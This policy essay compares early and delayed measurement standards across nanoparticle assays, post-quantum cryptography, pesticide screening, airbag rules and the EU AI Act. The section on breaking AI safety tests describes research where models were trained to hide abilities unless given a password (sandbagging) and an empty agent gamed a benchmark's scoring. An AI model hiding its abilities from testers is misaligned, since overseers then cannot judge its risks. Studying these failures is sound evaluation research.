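The standard that followed, ISO's *Nanotechnologies — In vitro MTS assay for measuring the cytotoxic effect of nanoparticles* (2018), draws on this study and two others. One of the other two, *Interlaboratory Evaluation of in Vitro Cytotoxicity and Inflammatory Responses to Engineered Nanomaterials*, found that variation between its eight laboratories fell significantly after they fixed technical problems from the first round. The standard requires controls and specifies "gentle aspiration" to remove the particles.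 It makes optional some of the steps that differed between the three studies. ISO has since confirmed the standard without revision.

A good written procedure was not enough to ensure valid results. *Improving Quality in Nanoparticle-Induced Cytotoxicity Testing by a Tiered Inter-Laboratory Comparison Study* (Nelissen, Haase and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which 15 European laboratories received the same cells, serum and particles, and a procedure in line with the ISO standard. Only four laboratories managed three valid runs with the toxic particle. The organisers then revised the procedure and trained the staff. Only six laboratories took part in the final round, and all of them produced three valid runs, but the spread between laboratories fell only slightly, from 26.8% of the average to 23.0%. Counting only valid runs, the spread in the earlier round had been 16.9%, so rejecting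 bad runs may have helped more than the training.

This is good evidence that a shared procedure can improve a measurement, but weaker evidence for setting a formal standard early. The laboratories learned mostly from draft procedures they could change freely, and ISO published its standard ten years after researchers had recognised the problem. The work also improved repeatability much more than construct validity. ISO warns that one screening assay is generally not enough to judge a particle's toxicity. AI laboratories could likewise learn to get the same score from a cyber test that reveals little about real attacks.

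### Candidate standards that invite attack

In cryptography, the prospect of a standard leads researchers to look for faults before anyone adopts it. In 2016 NIST invited proposals for encryption and signature methods that could resist attacks by quantum computers. It published the candidates, and researchers around the world spent years trying to break them. A successful attack on a likely US standard can make a cryptographer's reputation, so the competition attracts work that NIST doesn't have to pay for.

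SIKE, one of the candidates for encryption, had been in NIST's process for more than four years when it advanced to a fourth round in early July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022). SIDH is the method on which SIKE was built. Their program recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had already chosen another encryption method based on different mathematics, so it didn't have to start again.

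HAWK, a candidate for digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described an attack that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found while working with one researcher. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. If breaking a key previously took about 2^128 steps, it would now take about 2^64. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), before anyone had deployed it.

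The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to use. If AI makes this kind of review cheap, a standards body may be able to examine candidates more thoroughly in a few months than it used to in years. But surviving review doesn't prove a candidate is safe, since both SIKE and HAWK had survived years of it.

A competition provides much of the benefit of an early standard without the lock-in. It gives researchers the same candidates to study and a reason to study them, while nobody has to comply with a candidate or buy a certificate. Companies may still adopt a favoured candidate early, but they know it could fail.

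### Can anyone decisively break an AI safety test?

An attack on a cipher is decisive because the designers make a precise claim and anyone can check the result. If an attacker recovers the secret key in an hour, the claim that it would take billions of years is false.

Some conclusions from AI tests are just as easy to refute. If testers report that a model can't complete a certain attack, one successful run proves them wrong. But that run refutes only their conclusion about that model, and may not discredit the test itself.

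To show that a test is flawed, someone has to build a system that it scores incorrectly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) came close to this with an agent that did nothing. The agent scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, because the scoring counted some empty responses as successes.

An attack on a test for dangerous abilities has to do the opposite and make a capable model appear incapable. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024), in *AI Sandbagging*, trained models to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password. This shows that a low score doesn't always mean low ability. However, unlike SIKE's designers, a test's designers can reply that real developers don't train their models this way, or that their test would catch a model that hid its abilities for other reasons.

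A standards committee could make such attacks more decisive by agreeing in advance on what would count as a failed test. For example, outside teams could submit models with hidden dangerous abilities, and the committee could reject any test that missed more than 10% of them. A test would have to catch 29 out of 29 randomly chosen models to show, with 95% confidence, that its miss rate was below 10%. Even then, the result would apply only to models like those submitted, and a model that learned to deceive testers on its own might do so differently.

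Tests of whether models behave well when unobserved are the hardest to prove wrong, because people disagree about what the model should do. There is no agreed right answer to check the test's results against.

### Evidence for crowding out

An official test can draw effort away from better ones. Funders may ask applicants to report results on it, and journals may expect a comparison with earlier scores. Companies will pay first for the test that the law requires and may have little left for others. The experts who write and run the official test are often the people who could design its replacement, and the official test leaves them less time to do so.

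Suppose a mature test would take three years to develop, and an early standard occupies 30% of the researchers who could work on it. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, the test will take about 4.3 years instead. To avoid this delay, the standard would have to make the remaining researchers about 43% more productive, perhaps by supplying comparable data.

There is little direct evidence of how large these effects are. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch et al., 2021) found that between 2015 and 2020, work within many areas of machine learning became increasingly concentrated on a few datasets. No law required this, so a legal standard might increase the concentration further. But the study doesn't show that spreading work across more datasets would have produced better methods.

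Hoelzemann and colleagues come closer to measuring the loss from crowding out better methods in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*. In their experiment, people searched among projects of unknown value. When the researchers revealed the value of a good but not outstanding project, people explored less and could end up with worse results than with no information. An early AI safety test that works fairly well may similarly discourage researchers from looking for a better one. A clearly bad test would probably crowd out less, because researchers would keep looking.

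The nanoparticle case shows no obvious crowding out. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre took part in the MTS study, but also led a twelve-laboratory comparison of a rival test. That test counts the colonies that surviving cells form, so it has no colour reading for particles to interfere with. The centre recommended it as a first choice within a group of tests. Four years after ISO published its MTS standard, *Standardization of an in vitro assay matrix to assess cytotoxicity* (2022) was still comparing several kinds of assay. The ISO standard recommends using other assays alongside the MTS test, which may have left room for them.

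A government requirement can redirect a lot of money without crowding out a rival. In 1990 the US government began requiring its agencies to buy networks that used OSI, a set of anticipatory standards from ISO. Its rival TCP/IP, which the internet runs on, already worked and had its own users and funding. The government dropped the requirement in 1995. Agencies and suppliers had wasted money on OSI, but the better method survived. A new way of testing AI for deception might not survive if it depended on the same few experts and grants as the official test.

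### What AI efforts have changed so far

The closest AI equivalent of the nanoparticle study is a small joint exercise from November 2024, in which government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results. The exercise required an agreed plan but no formal standard.

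AILuminate is the most developed attempt at a common safety test. MLCommons, an industry and research association, created it through a working group that anyone could join. The test, described in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), sends a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. Other AI models judge the responses, and people check a small share of those judgements. The chatbot then receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

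Most of the grades are relative to a reference system. If the reference gives unacceptable responses to 2% of prompts, a chatbot must stay below 1% to earn Very Good, and gets Poor above 6%. Excellent requires less than 0.1% regardless of the reference. MLCommons can therefore make most grades stricter by choosing a better reference, without rewriting the definitions.

MLCommons has already corrected AILuminate once, using feedback on a 2024 trial version to build the first full version. The trial tested seven categories of hazard. Developers can now practice on public prompts, while the official prompts stay hidden. Hiding them makes it harder to train for the test, but also harder for outside laboratories to rerun the official test and find out where they disagree.

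Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the models judging the responses can be wrong and that the test covers only single exchanges. The test also provides little information about frontier risks such as cyberattacks by an AI agent. So far it has given people a common grade for how chatbots handle harmful requests, but nobody seems to have shown that chatbots with better grades cause less harm in use.

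In 2025 NIST began piloting "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it writes with public input and then offers to a standards body as a starting point. The first topics included documentation of models and datasets, and the testing and evaluation of AI. People can comment without joining a standards committee, and NIST can correct mistakes before anyone has to comply with the text.

Lane quotes NIST's view that the benefit of such work may come from "bringing the community closer to agreeing on a highly-impactful future standard". If so, a draft could succeed even if no committee adopted it. Lane also cites NIST's finding that relatively few projects of the main ISO/IEC committee on AI focus on measurement, which leaves plenty of room for more work. International standards often take about three years, so it is too early to expect one from a zero draft. The main change so far is in who can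 comment and when. A draft on how to plan and describe tests wouldn't by itself show whether two laboratories get the same result.

**The UK's AI Centre for Measurement** is at an earlier stage and hasn't yet visibly changed how anyone tests frontier models. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), AISI and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, are central to its work. A separate consortium, planned in the UK assurance roadmap, launched in June 2026, but its first-year tasks don't include a common test.

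NPL could still be very useful, because comparing laboratories is ordinary work for a measurement institute. NIST and its South Korean counterpart both took part in the nanoparticle study. The centre could ask five laboratories to run the same cyber test and include equivalents of that study's controls:

| Nanoparticle test | Equivalent in an AI cyber test |
|---|---|
| Confirm that all laboratories have genetically identical cells | Confirm that all laboratories have the same model version and safeguards |
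| Specify how to rinse the cells | Specify the token limit, tools and number of attempts |
| Include a poison with a known effect | Include a model that is known to solve the tasks |
| Include wells without cells | Include an agent that does nothing and should score zero |

If the laboratories disagreed, these controls would help them find out why. They could run the comparison before anyone wrote a formal standard, and repeat it whenever the tasks changed. The main obstacle would probably be access, since a developer would have to keep the same version of its model available to all five laboratories until they finished.

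## What waiting for validated tests has cost in other fields

In the simple model, the harm from waiting is whatever harm an early standard would have prevented before the mature one arrived. Two American programmes help show how large that harm can be. One screens pesticides for effects on hormones, and the other put airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. Both lost time because a law required better tests than regulators had, and both took more than a decade to get started. But opposition, budgets and politics caused much of the delay, and the years lost to them are not a reason to avoid waiting for better measurements.

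### How to estimate the cost of a delay

A rough estimate needs three numbers:

cost = d × (b − c)

Here d is the number of years the missing test delayed the rule, b is the harm the rule would have prevented each year once fully in effect, and c is the harm it would have caused each year.

The formula works even for products that people replace slowly. Suppose a device would save 1,000 lives a year if every car had it, and cars last ten years. Delaying the rule by a year leaves one year's new cars, a tenth of all cars, without the device. As a result, 100 more people die each year for ten years, or 1,000 altogether.

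The hardest number to estimate is often d, because several things can delay a rule at once. A year should count toward d only if the rule could have taken effect that year if a good test had existed.

### Screening pesticides for effects on hormones

In August 1996 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to screen pesticides for hormone-like effects, using "appropriate validated test systems". The agency had to start by August 1999, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EDSP Near Term Strategies for Implementation* (2024).

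EPA had no such tests. In 1998 it adopted a two-tier plan. Tier 1 tests would show whether a chemical could interact with the oestrogen, androgen or thyroid systems, and Tier 2 tests would show whether it did harm and at what dose. For each laboratory test, EPA had to choose a procedure, try it out, run a validation study and have outside scientists review the results. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Timeline* (2024) lists new advisory bodies for this work in 2001 and 2004, and a review of the whole first tier in 2008. EPA sent companies the first test orders in October 2009, ten years after the deadline.

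Those orders covered 67 chemicals, but 15 soon dropped out. Cowles and Dix (2015) reported in *News from the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program* that seven of the 15 were inert ingredients, and that most of their manufacturers chose to leave the pesticide market. So the orders changed what companies sold before anyone had a test result, though they may have removed harmless chemicals too.

In June 2015 EPA published results for the other 52 and recommended further tests for 18 of them. It did not finish its Tier 2 procedures for fish, amphibians and quail until two months later. That June, EPA also released partial results for over 1,800 chemicals from a faster method, which used automated laboratory tests and a computer model. The method covered only the oestrogen receptor, but it was already overtaking Tier 1, which was too slow and expensive to handle the roughly 10,000 chemicals EPA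 had to consider.

*EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021), by the EPA Office of Inspector General, found that testing then stalled. The 52 chemicals tested were about 4% of the 1,315 pesticides registered in 2020. That total had grown by 425 since 1999, about eight times the number tested. Congress had asked EPA for 25 test orders a year from a second list of 109 chemicals, but EPA had issued none.

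Measurement problems explain little of this later delay. Staff and managers blamed a lack of support from earlier leaders, and one employee said those leaders had told them to act as if the programme had lost its funding. But Congress had kept funding it. The White House proposed $4.3 million for 2017 and Congress provided $7.5 million, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program* (2019). By 2021 the programme had about four full-time staff but enough money for at least seven.

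Managers had also reassessed the 17 chemicals that EPA's scientists wanted to test further on wildlife. They used a new approach that outside scientists had not reviewed, and proposed in a draft that none of the 17 needed those tests. They did not reassess the 35 chemicals already judged to need no more tests, and the inspector general warned that this could look biased.

EPA relaunched the programme in October 2023, narrowing its focus to conventional pesticides and human health. According to its *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Update* (2023), EPA had adequate oestrogen and androgen data for only 20% of those pesticides and divided the other 317 into three groups. In late 2024 it demanded data on 24 of the most urgent, and in December it settled a lawsuit over the delays (EPA, 2025). In August 2026 EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP)* page still described the programme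 as "rebuilding".

| Period | What happened | Chemicals through Tier 1 by the end | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1999 to October 2009 | EPA validated its first tests | 0 | Measurement |
| October 2009 to June 2015 | Companies ran the tests and EPA reviewed them | 52 | Ordinary testing and review, with Tier 2 unfinished |
| June 2015 to October 2023 | EPA ordered almost no further tests | 52 | Leadership and staffing |
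| Since October 2023 | EPA began to demand data on urgent cases | 52, with data requested on 24 more pesticides | Limited resources, and no fast tests for thyroid effects |

Waiting for validated tests accounts for up to ten years of EPA's delay. The figure may be somewhat lower, because EPA also did not settle its list of chemicals and its procedures for issuing orders until April 2009.

The cost of those ten years is much less certain. The inspector general cites a 2016 study in *The Lancet* that put the annual cost associated with hormone-disrupting pesticides in the United States at $42 billion. If screening had prevented 1% of that each year, the ten-year delay would have cost $4.2 billion, but nobody knows whether 1% is right. A new United Nations assessment links exposure to numerous health problems (Environmental Health News, *Global report on endocrine disruptors calls for urgent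 action*, 2026). That makes a substantial cost more plausible, but it doesn't show how much harm earlier screening would have prevented.

EPA also had other ways to act while it waited for the new tests. Between August 1999 and September 2009, it reviewed 1,095 pesticides and regulated 79 of them because of their effects on hormones. The only protection lost to the delay was what the new tests would have added.

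### Automatic restraints in cars

US regulators required seat belts in new cars from the late 1960s, but too few people wore them. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring restraints that work without action by the driver or passengers. At first this meant airbags, and later it also included seat belts that fasten automatically. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), reproduced by FindLaw, there had been about 60 official notices on the subject.

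| Year | Decision | When new cars would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | The department proposes the rule | January 1972 |
| 1970–72 | Regulators adopt the rule, then amend it | July 1973, later August 1975 |
| 1972 | A court rejects the crash-test dummy | A reasonable time after a better specification |
| 1975 | Regulators extend the deadline | August 1976 |
| 1976 | The transportation secretary suspends the rule | No date |
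| 1977 | His successor issues a new rule | Model years 1982 to 1984 |
| 1981 | Regulators rescind it | No date |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court overturns the rescission | No date |
| After 1983 | The department adopts a new rule | Four-year phase-in from September 1986 |

The 1972 decision is the clearest case of a poor measurement delaying the rule. The law required safety standards to be "objective", and carmakers complained that the specification for the test dummy was so loose that different dummies gave different results. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), admitted that the specification was incomplete and promised not to penalise a manufacturer for a test failure caused by the dummy.

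In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit found that promise inadequate. The court agreed that the government could make carmakers invent a new safety device, but ruled that it could not also make them invent the instrument for measuring it. It told NHTSA to write a better specification and delay the rule until carmakers had had time to use it.

One judge dissented, warning that the decision would "postpone indefinitely" a device that could save many lives. He thought the law let NHTSA set the injury limits first and finish the crash-test dummy later.

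According to Rhule, writing for the agency, NHTSA created new regulations for crash-test dummies in 1973, so it solved this problem fairly quickly. The later delays had other causes. In 1976 Secretary William Coleman found automatic restraints technically and economically feasible but suspended the rule requiring them because he expected the public to resist them. The Supreme Court wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" for nearly a decade.

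NHTSA rescinded the next version in 1981 because of how carmakers planned to comply. It had expected airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. Carmakers instead planned automatic belts for about 99%, and people could permanently detach most of them. NHTSA said it could no longer predict a large increase in restraint use.

The Supreme Court held that NHTSA had failed to justify this decision. If detachable belts didn't work, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags. The court said an agency may withdraw a safety rule because of serious uncertainty, but it must explain the evidence it has and should generally explain why it is dropping the rule without first looking for more. After the ruling, the Department of Transportation adopted the rule that finally took effect, according to a Justice Department brief.

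### What the delay to automatic restraints cost

In 1977 NHTSA estimated that automatic restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and over 100,000 serious injuries a year. That number of deaths was about a quarter of the 46,300 road deaths in 1982. The estimate was probably too high, because most of the belts carmakers planned to install to meet the rule would have been detachable.

NHTSA estimated that frontal airbags saved about 2,800 lives in 2017. They would probably have saved more per year in the 1970s, when fewer people wore seat belts. By 2017 about nine in ten people in front seats wore them, which left fewer lives for airbags to save.

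The delay from August 1975 to the start of the phase-in was about 11 years. The dummy caused at most one year of that delay, and a full year only if it was the sole reason for the 1975 extension. Even with a perfect test, Coleman's suspension would have stopped the rule from the following year onward.

| | At 12,000 lives a year | At 2,800 lives a year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole delay (11 years) | 132,000 | About 31,000 |
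| Delay due to the test (at most 1 year) | 12,000 | 2,800 |

The whole delay may well have led to tens of thousands of deaths, but blaming them all on a lack of good tests would overstate the harm from waiting for measurements by a factor of about eleven. The causes are hard to separate completely, though. The 1972 ruling left the rule without legal force while opposition grew, and in 1974 Congress gave itself the power to veto any new version. With a better dummy, the rule might have been in force before Coleman took office, and suspending it would have been harder once factories were fitting the devices.

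### Early airbags and children

The table leaves out the harm airbags caused. US regulators attributed about 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags inflating in low-speed crashes. Many of the victims were children, and some were small adults sitting close to the steering wheel. Almost 90% of the deaths were in cars built before 1998.

The official test was partly responsible. It put an unbelted dummy the size of an average man into a crash at 30 miles an hour. To stop a man that heavy in time, an airbag had to inflate so quickly and forcefully that it could kill a child close to it. In 1997 NHTSA allowed a gentler test so that manufacturers could reduce the force. Its later test procedure, *Occupant Crash Protection*, includes dummies representing children aged one, three and six.

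These deaths averaged about 15 a year, so subtracting them barely changes the estimates above. But airbags might have killed more children if they had arrived in 1975, when fewer children wore belts or sat in the back.

Waiting did not prevent these deaths either. In 1972 the carmakers had also argued that the dummy poorly predicted how people would be injured, but the court found no need to decide that. The court asked for dummies that gave consistent results, and NHTSA supplied them. As with the nanoparticle test, the results became more repeatable, but the test still didn't measure the danger to a child.

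### How far this applies to AI

A pesticide is the same molecule after ten years of validation, but several generations of frontier models would come out during even a one-year delay like the one for the dummy. Researchers would then have to show that the finished test still worked on the latest model. This makes both waiting and adopting a test early less attractive, because either test may not stay valid for long.

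Not knowing the size of the harm is a bigger obstacle to using the formula. NHTSA could count road deaths, but nobody has a comparable count for frontier AI, and most of the harm that worries people hasn't happened. Suppose one expert thinks a cyber test would prevent $100 million of damage a year and another thinks $10 billion. They would put the cost of a two-year delay at $200 million and $20 billion, even if they agreed about the quality of the test. The pesticide case is closer to AI in this respect, since the benefit of screening is still unknown thirty years after Congress ordered it.

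The legal problem applies more directly to AI. Apollo Research expected that companies might challenge weak AI tests in court, as carmakers successfully did with a weak safety test in 1972. A law that makes safety duties depend on a validated test gives opponents a reason to dispute the test, and leaves the public with less protection if they win. The EU has already postponed parts of its AI Act while it waits for standards.

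Lawmakers can reduce this risk by letting regulators act on other evidence in the meantime, as EPA did with the 79 pesticides. An AI regulator could restrict a model after a serious incident, or after outside experts broke its safeguards, without waiting for an agreed score. But companies would find such decisions harder to predict, and nobody could easily check whether the regulator had treated similar models alike.

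## The EU AI Act: a law that had to wait for its standards

The EU passed its AI Act before anyone had written the standards that companies would need in order to follow it. When the standards were late, legislators postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months.

High-risk systems include stand-alone software in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. Frontier models fall under separate rules for general-purpose AI, so this case is only indirectly relevant to frontier safety tests, as an example of what can happen when a law depends on standards that don't exist yet.

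### How the Act relies on standards

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The AI Act does the same. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes them. The Commission then checks each one against the law before citing it in the Official Journal. Companies that follow a cited standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, and the Commission explains that authorities that doubt a company's compliance have to disprove it.

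Companies may also comply without a harmonised standard. But then a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to work out for itself how accurate the law requires the software to be, and a regulator may later disagree.

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It has not asked for any on general-purpose models. Developers of those models can follow the code of practice instead, but doing so doesn't create a presumption that they comply with the Act.

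### Missed deadlines

The main dates come from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* and from *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a set of slides that JTC 21 presented to EU governments.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
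| June 2025 | The Commission issues a new request, with a deadline of August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone the high-risk duties |
| July 2026 | The EU publishes the final version, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
| October 2026 | Only one of the requested standards is out |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for stand-alone high-risk systems |
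| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The second deadline was too late to help companies much. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, the same month in which CEN and CENELEC were supposed to adopt the standards, and the Commission would then have to review them. By September 2025, JTC 21 expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, so companies might have had to comply before receiving them.

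JTC 21 said the standards were delayed because they were complex and the first of their kind, because members from more than 20 countries had to agree on them, and because many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard before. The European Commission also found problems when about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said the main problems were with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

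The Commission considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the Act's rules on quality management. It rejected the standard because its aims and its concept of "risk" differed from the Act's.

### A conditional start or a fixed date

The Commission proposed postponing the duties until a set time after it had confirmed that harmonised standards or other compliance tools were available, with final dates in case that took too long. The Council and the European Parliament rejected this and kept only the final dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

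| | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | Six months after confirmation, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products | Twelve months after confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

Under the Commission's version, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started on 1 July 2027 if the Commission had confirmed on 1 January that the tools were ready. That is five months earlier than under the final law. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date for those systems.

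Like the revised case for waiting, the proposal combined a condition with a deadline. But the condition gave companies that wanted to put off compliance a reason to delay the standards, because finishing them would have brought the duties forward. Such companies can send experts to the committee writing the standards. The Commission could have reduced this problem by using other tools, such as its own guidance, to start the countdown to the duties.

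Fixed dates give companies a better incentive, because finishing the standards early gives them longer to prepare without bringing the duties forward, while finishing late leaves them with duties and no standard to rely on. But this works only if companies believe the dates. The EU published the postponement on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original date, so companies that had prepared for August had spent money early, and those that had bet on a delay were right. If the standards are late again in autumn 2027, companies can use the same arguments to ask for more time.

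Industry groups disagreed over whether the duties should start on fixed dates or depend on when standards were ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that SME United, which represents small firms, wanted to link the duties to the availability of standards and guidance. Two telecoms associations asked for a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, preferred fixed dates and proposed the two that legislators eventually chose.

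The postponement also increases the number of systems that will be exempt after 2027. If a company has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A company could release its applicant-ranking software in November 2027 and still be selling it unchanged in 2029. Most AI developers update their products often, which should limit the exemption's effect, but the exemption gives them a reason to delay improvements that would count as significant.

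### The emergency procedure of October 2025

A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body, and then a formal vote by the members of CEN and CENELEC. In October 2025 the two bodies agreed to shorten this process for the AI standards by allowing a draft that passes its enquiry to skip the formal vote. When a draft skips the vote, the committee leaves the comments for the next version, which it is to start preparing immediately after publication. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the measures exceptional and temporary. The bodies also asked JTC 21 to have a small group of its active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would then see the drafts "for information and final comments" before the enquiry.

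This is early standardization with a promise of revision, but the promise is weaker than a good provisional standard would make. CEN and CENELEC said when work on the next version would begin but gave no deadline for finishing it, and the first version has no expiry date. The people who would revise it are also likely to be busy with the other late standards.

Suppose a university points out during the enquiry that a robustness test misses a common kind of failure. The committee could correct the test before the vote under the usual procedure, but the emergency procedure would allow it to publish the test with a known fault. If the Commission then cited the standard, companies could use it to show compliance until a corrected version had gone through drafting, enquiry and review.

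The procedure has one advantage over an ordinary promise to revise, because the committee starts with a list of specific comments. The Commission's review is also a safeguard. Its checklist covers whether a standard leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether its tests are reproducible, and the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. But no event obliges anyone to object, so the objection process is not a revision trigger.

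Skipping the vote seems reasonable for a process standard, where a mistake may mean unnecessary paperwork or a missing record. It is riskier for a test standard, because a mistake there could give unsafe systems a legal presumption of compliance.

### What came first

The first standard to appear was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. It covers how a company governs, documents and controls the development and maintenance of its AI systems, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents it as a route to meeting Article 17 of the Act. It is a process standard and sets no safety metric, so a company that sells applicant-ranking software can use it to set up procedures but not to determine how often the software may wrongly reject someone.

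The standards on risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Cybersecurity here means protecting an AI system from attack, whereas AISI's cyber tests measure a model's ability to attack others. A committee can write much of a risk management standard without agreeing on a metric. Standards for accuracy and robustness are harder to write because the committee has to decide what to measure across products as different as exam-marking software and border control systems. The Commission's demand for reproducible tests is also difficult to meet when small changes in method can alter an AI system's score.

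Immature AI measurement may well explain why the standards for accuracy and robustness are late, but it can't be the only reason the Act had to wait. EN 18286 needed no safety metric, and it still came out more than a year after the original deadline.

The original deadline was probably unrealistic, because it allowed 23 months and the average European standard takes about six years. At that pace, the standards requested in May 2023 would arrive in May 2029, after both of the new start dates. JTC 21 was slow for the law's timetable but not by the usual pace of European standard-setting, and the Commission could have known this when it set the deadline.

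### Common specifications and the 2026 reform

If harmonised standards fail or don't arrive, the Act allows the European Commission to adopt common specifications, its own technical rules that also create a presumption of compliance. The Commission wrote in February 2026 that it was not planning any. It would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory, and it might issue guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime.

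A credible threat of common specifications would give companies on the committee a reason to finish, since most would rather help write the rules than have the Commission write them. The Commission gave up some of that pressure by saying it had no plans for common specifications. But taking over the drafting would not give the Commission a valid measure of robustness if nobody has one, and it would need advice from many of the same experts.

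Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warns in *Common Specifications* that extending common specifications to more EU laws before a wider reform of standard-setting could also cause fragmentation and uncertainty.

The Commission proposed that reform in October 2026. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) lists its main parts:

- clearer deadlines for standards that the Commission requests
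- common specifications as a "targeted fallback"
- more use of technical specifications from outside the European bodies
- help from other standards organisations where a need is urgent or highly specialised
- interim documents that companies could use to support a claim of compliance while the full standard is in progress.

The Commission estimates that these changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the Council still have to agree to them.

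Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology. She notes that the current rules have adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software. Four years from the original request would have been May 2027, giving companies about seven months with the AI standards before the first duties start. Four years is still very long for frontier AI. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber task that the best models can complete would double about ten times in that period.

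The interim documents may therefore matter more than the shorter average. They could work as provisional standards if they expire once the full standard arrives and the committee can correct them quickly.

### Who can see the committee's work

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the AI standards and that the public could not see whom the experts represented. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in a survey run by a JTC 21 task group.

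Outsiders can't easily check this. The committee's membership list doesn't give professional affiliations, its working documents are confidential, and the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. The Commission told the campaign group that it had no documents showing who the experts worked for. Even an accurate headcount wouldn't show who had the most influence, especially over the six drafts that went to a small group.

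The Commission opposed applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its advisory groups, because they would exclude the companies that build AI systems and know most about them. That justifies letting those companies take part, but not hiding which experts work for them.

The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviewed the content of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to push those bodies to be more open, and suggested several ways to do so.

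More openness would also make it easier to tell whether delay was deliberate. If some members had slowed the standards down on purpose, the public would have had little chance of finding out.

### Did the postponement protect anyone?

Supporters of the postponement say it spared companies from complying with unfinished rules. According to the Commission's consultations, the lack of standards and guidance had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The problem is worse for small firms, which can't afford to hire lawyers to interpret each requirement and then redo the work when a standard appears. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

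Critics reply that the people the Act was meant to protect have to wait longer because the standards bodies missed their deadlines. A job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring system in early 2027 won't have the protection that the Act originally promised from August 2026. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, was among those concerned about the delay. The companies that help draft the standards also benefit from the extra time, although there is no public evidence that any of them deliberately slowed the work.

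Nobody has shown which side is right about the size of the harm. The Commission called its amendments technical and did no separate impact assessment, so there is no estimate of lost protection to compare with its estimated savings of €68–204 million. If the duties would have prevented more harm than that over the same period, the postponement did more harm than good. They would probably have been less effective at first, because some countries were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce them.

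Some critics think the postponement did not fix the Act's main problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only gave the EU more time. If she is right, companies will face the same excessive requirements in December 2027, whether or not the standards are ready.

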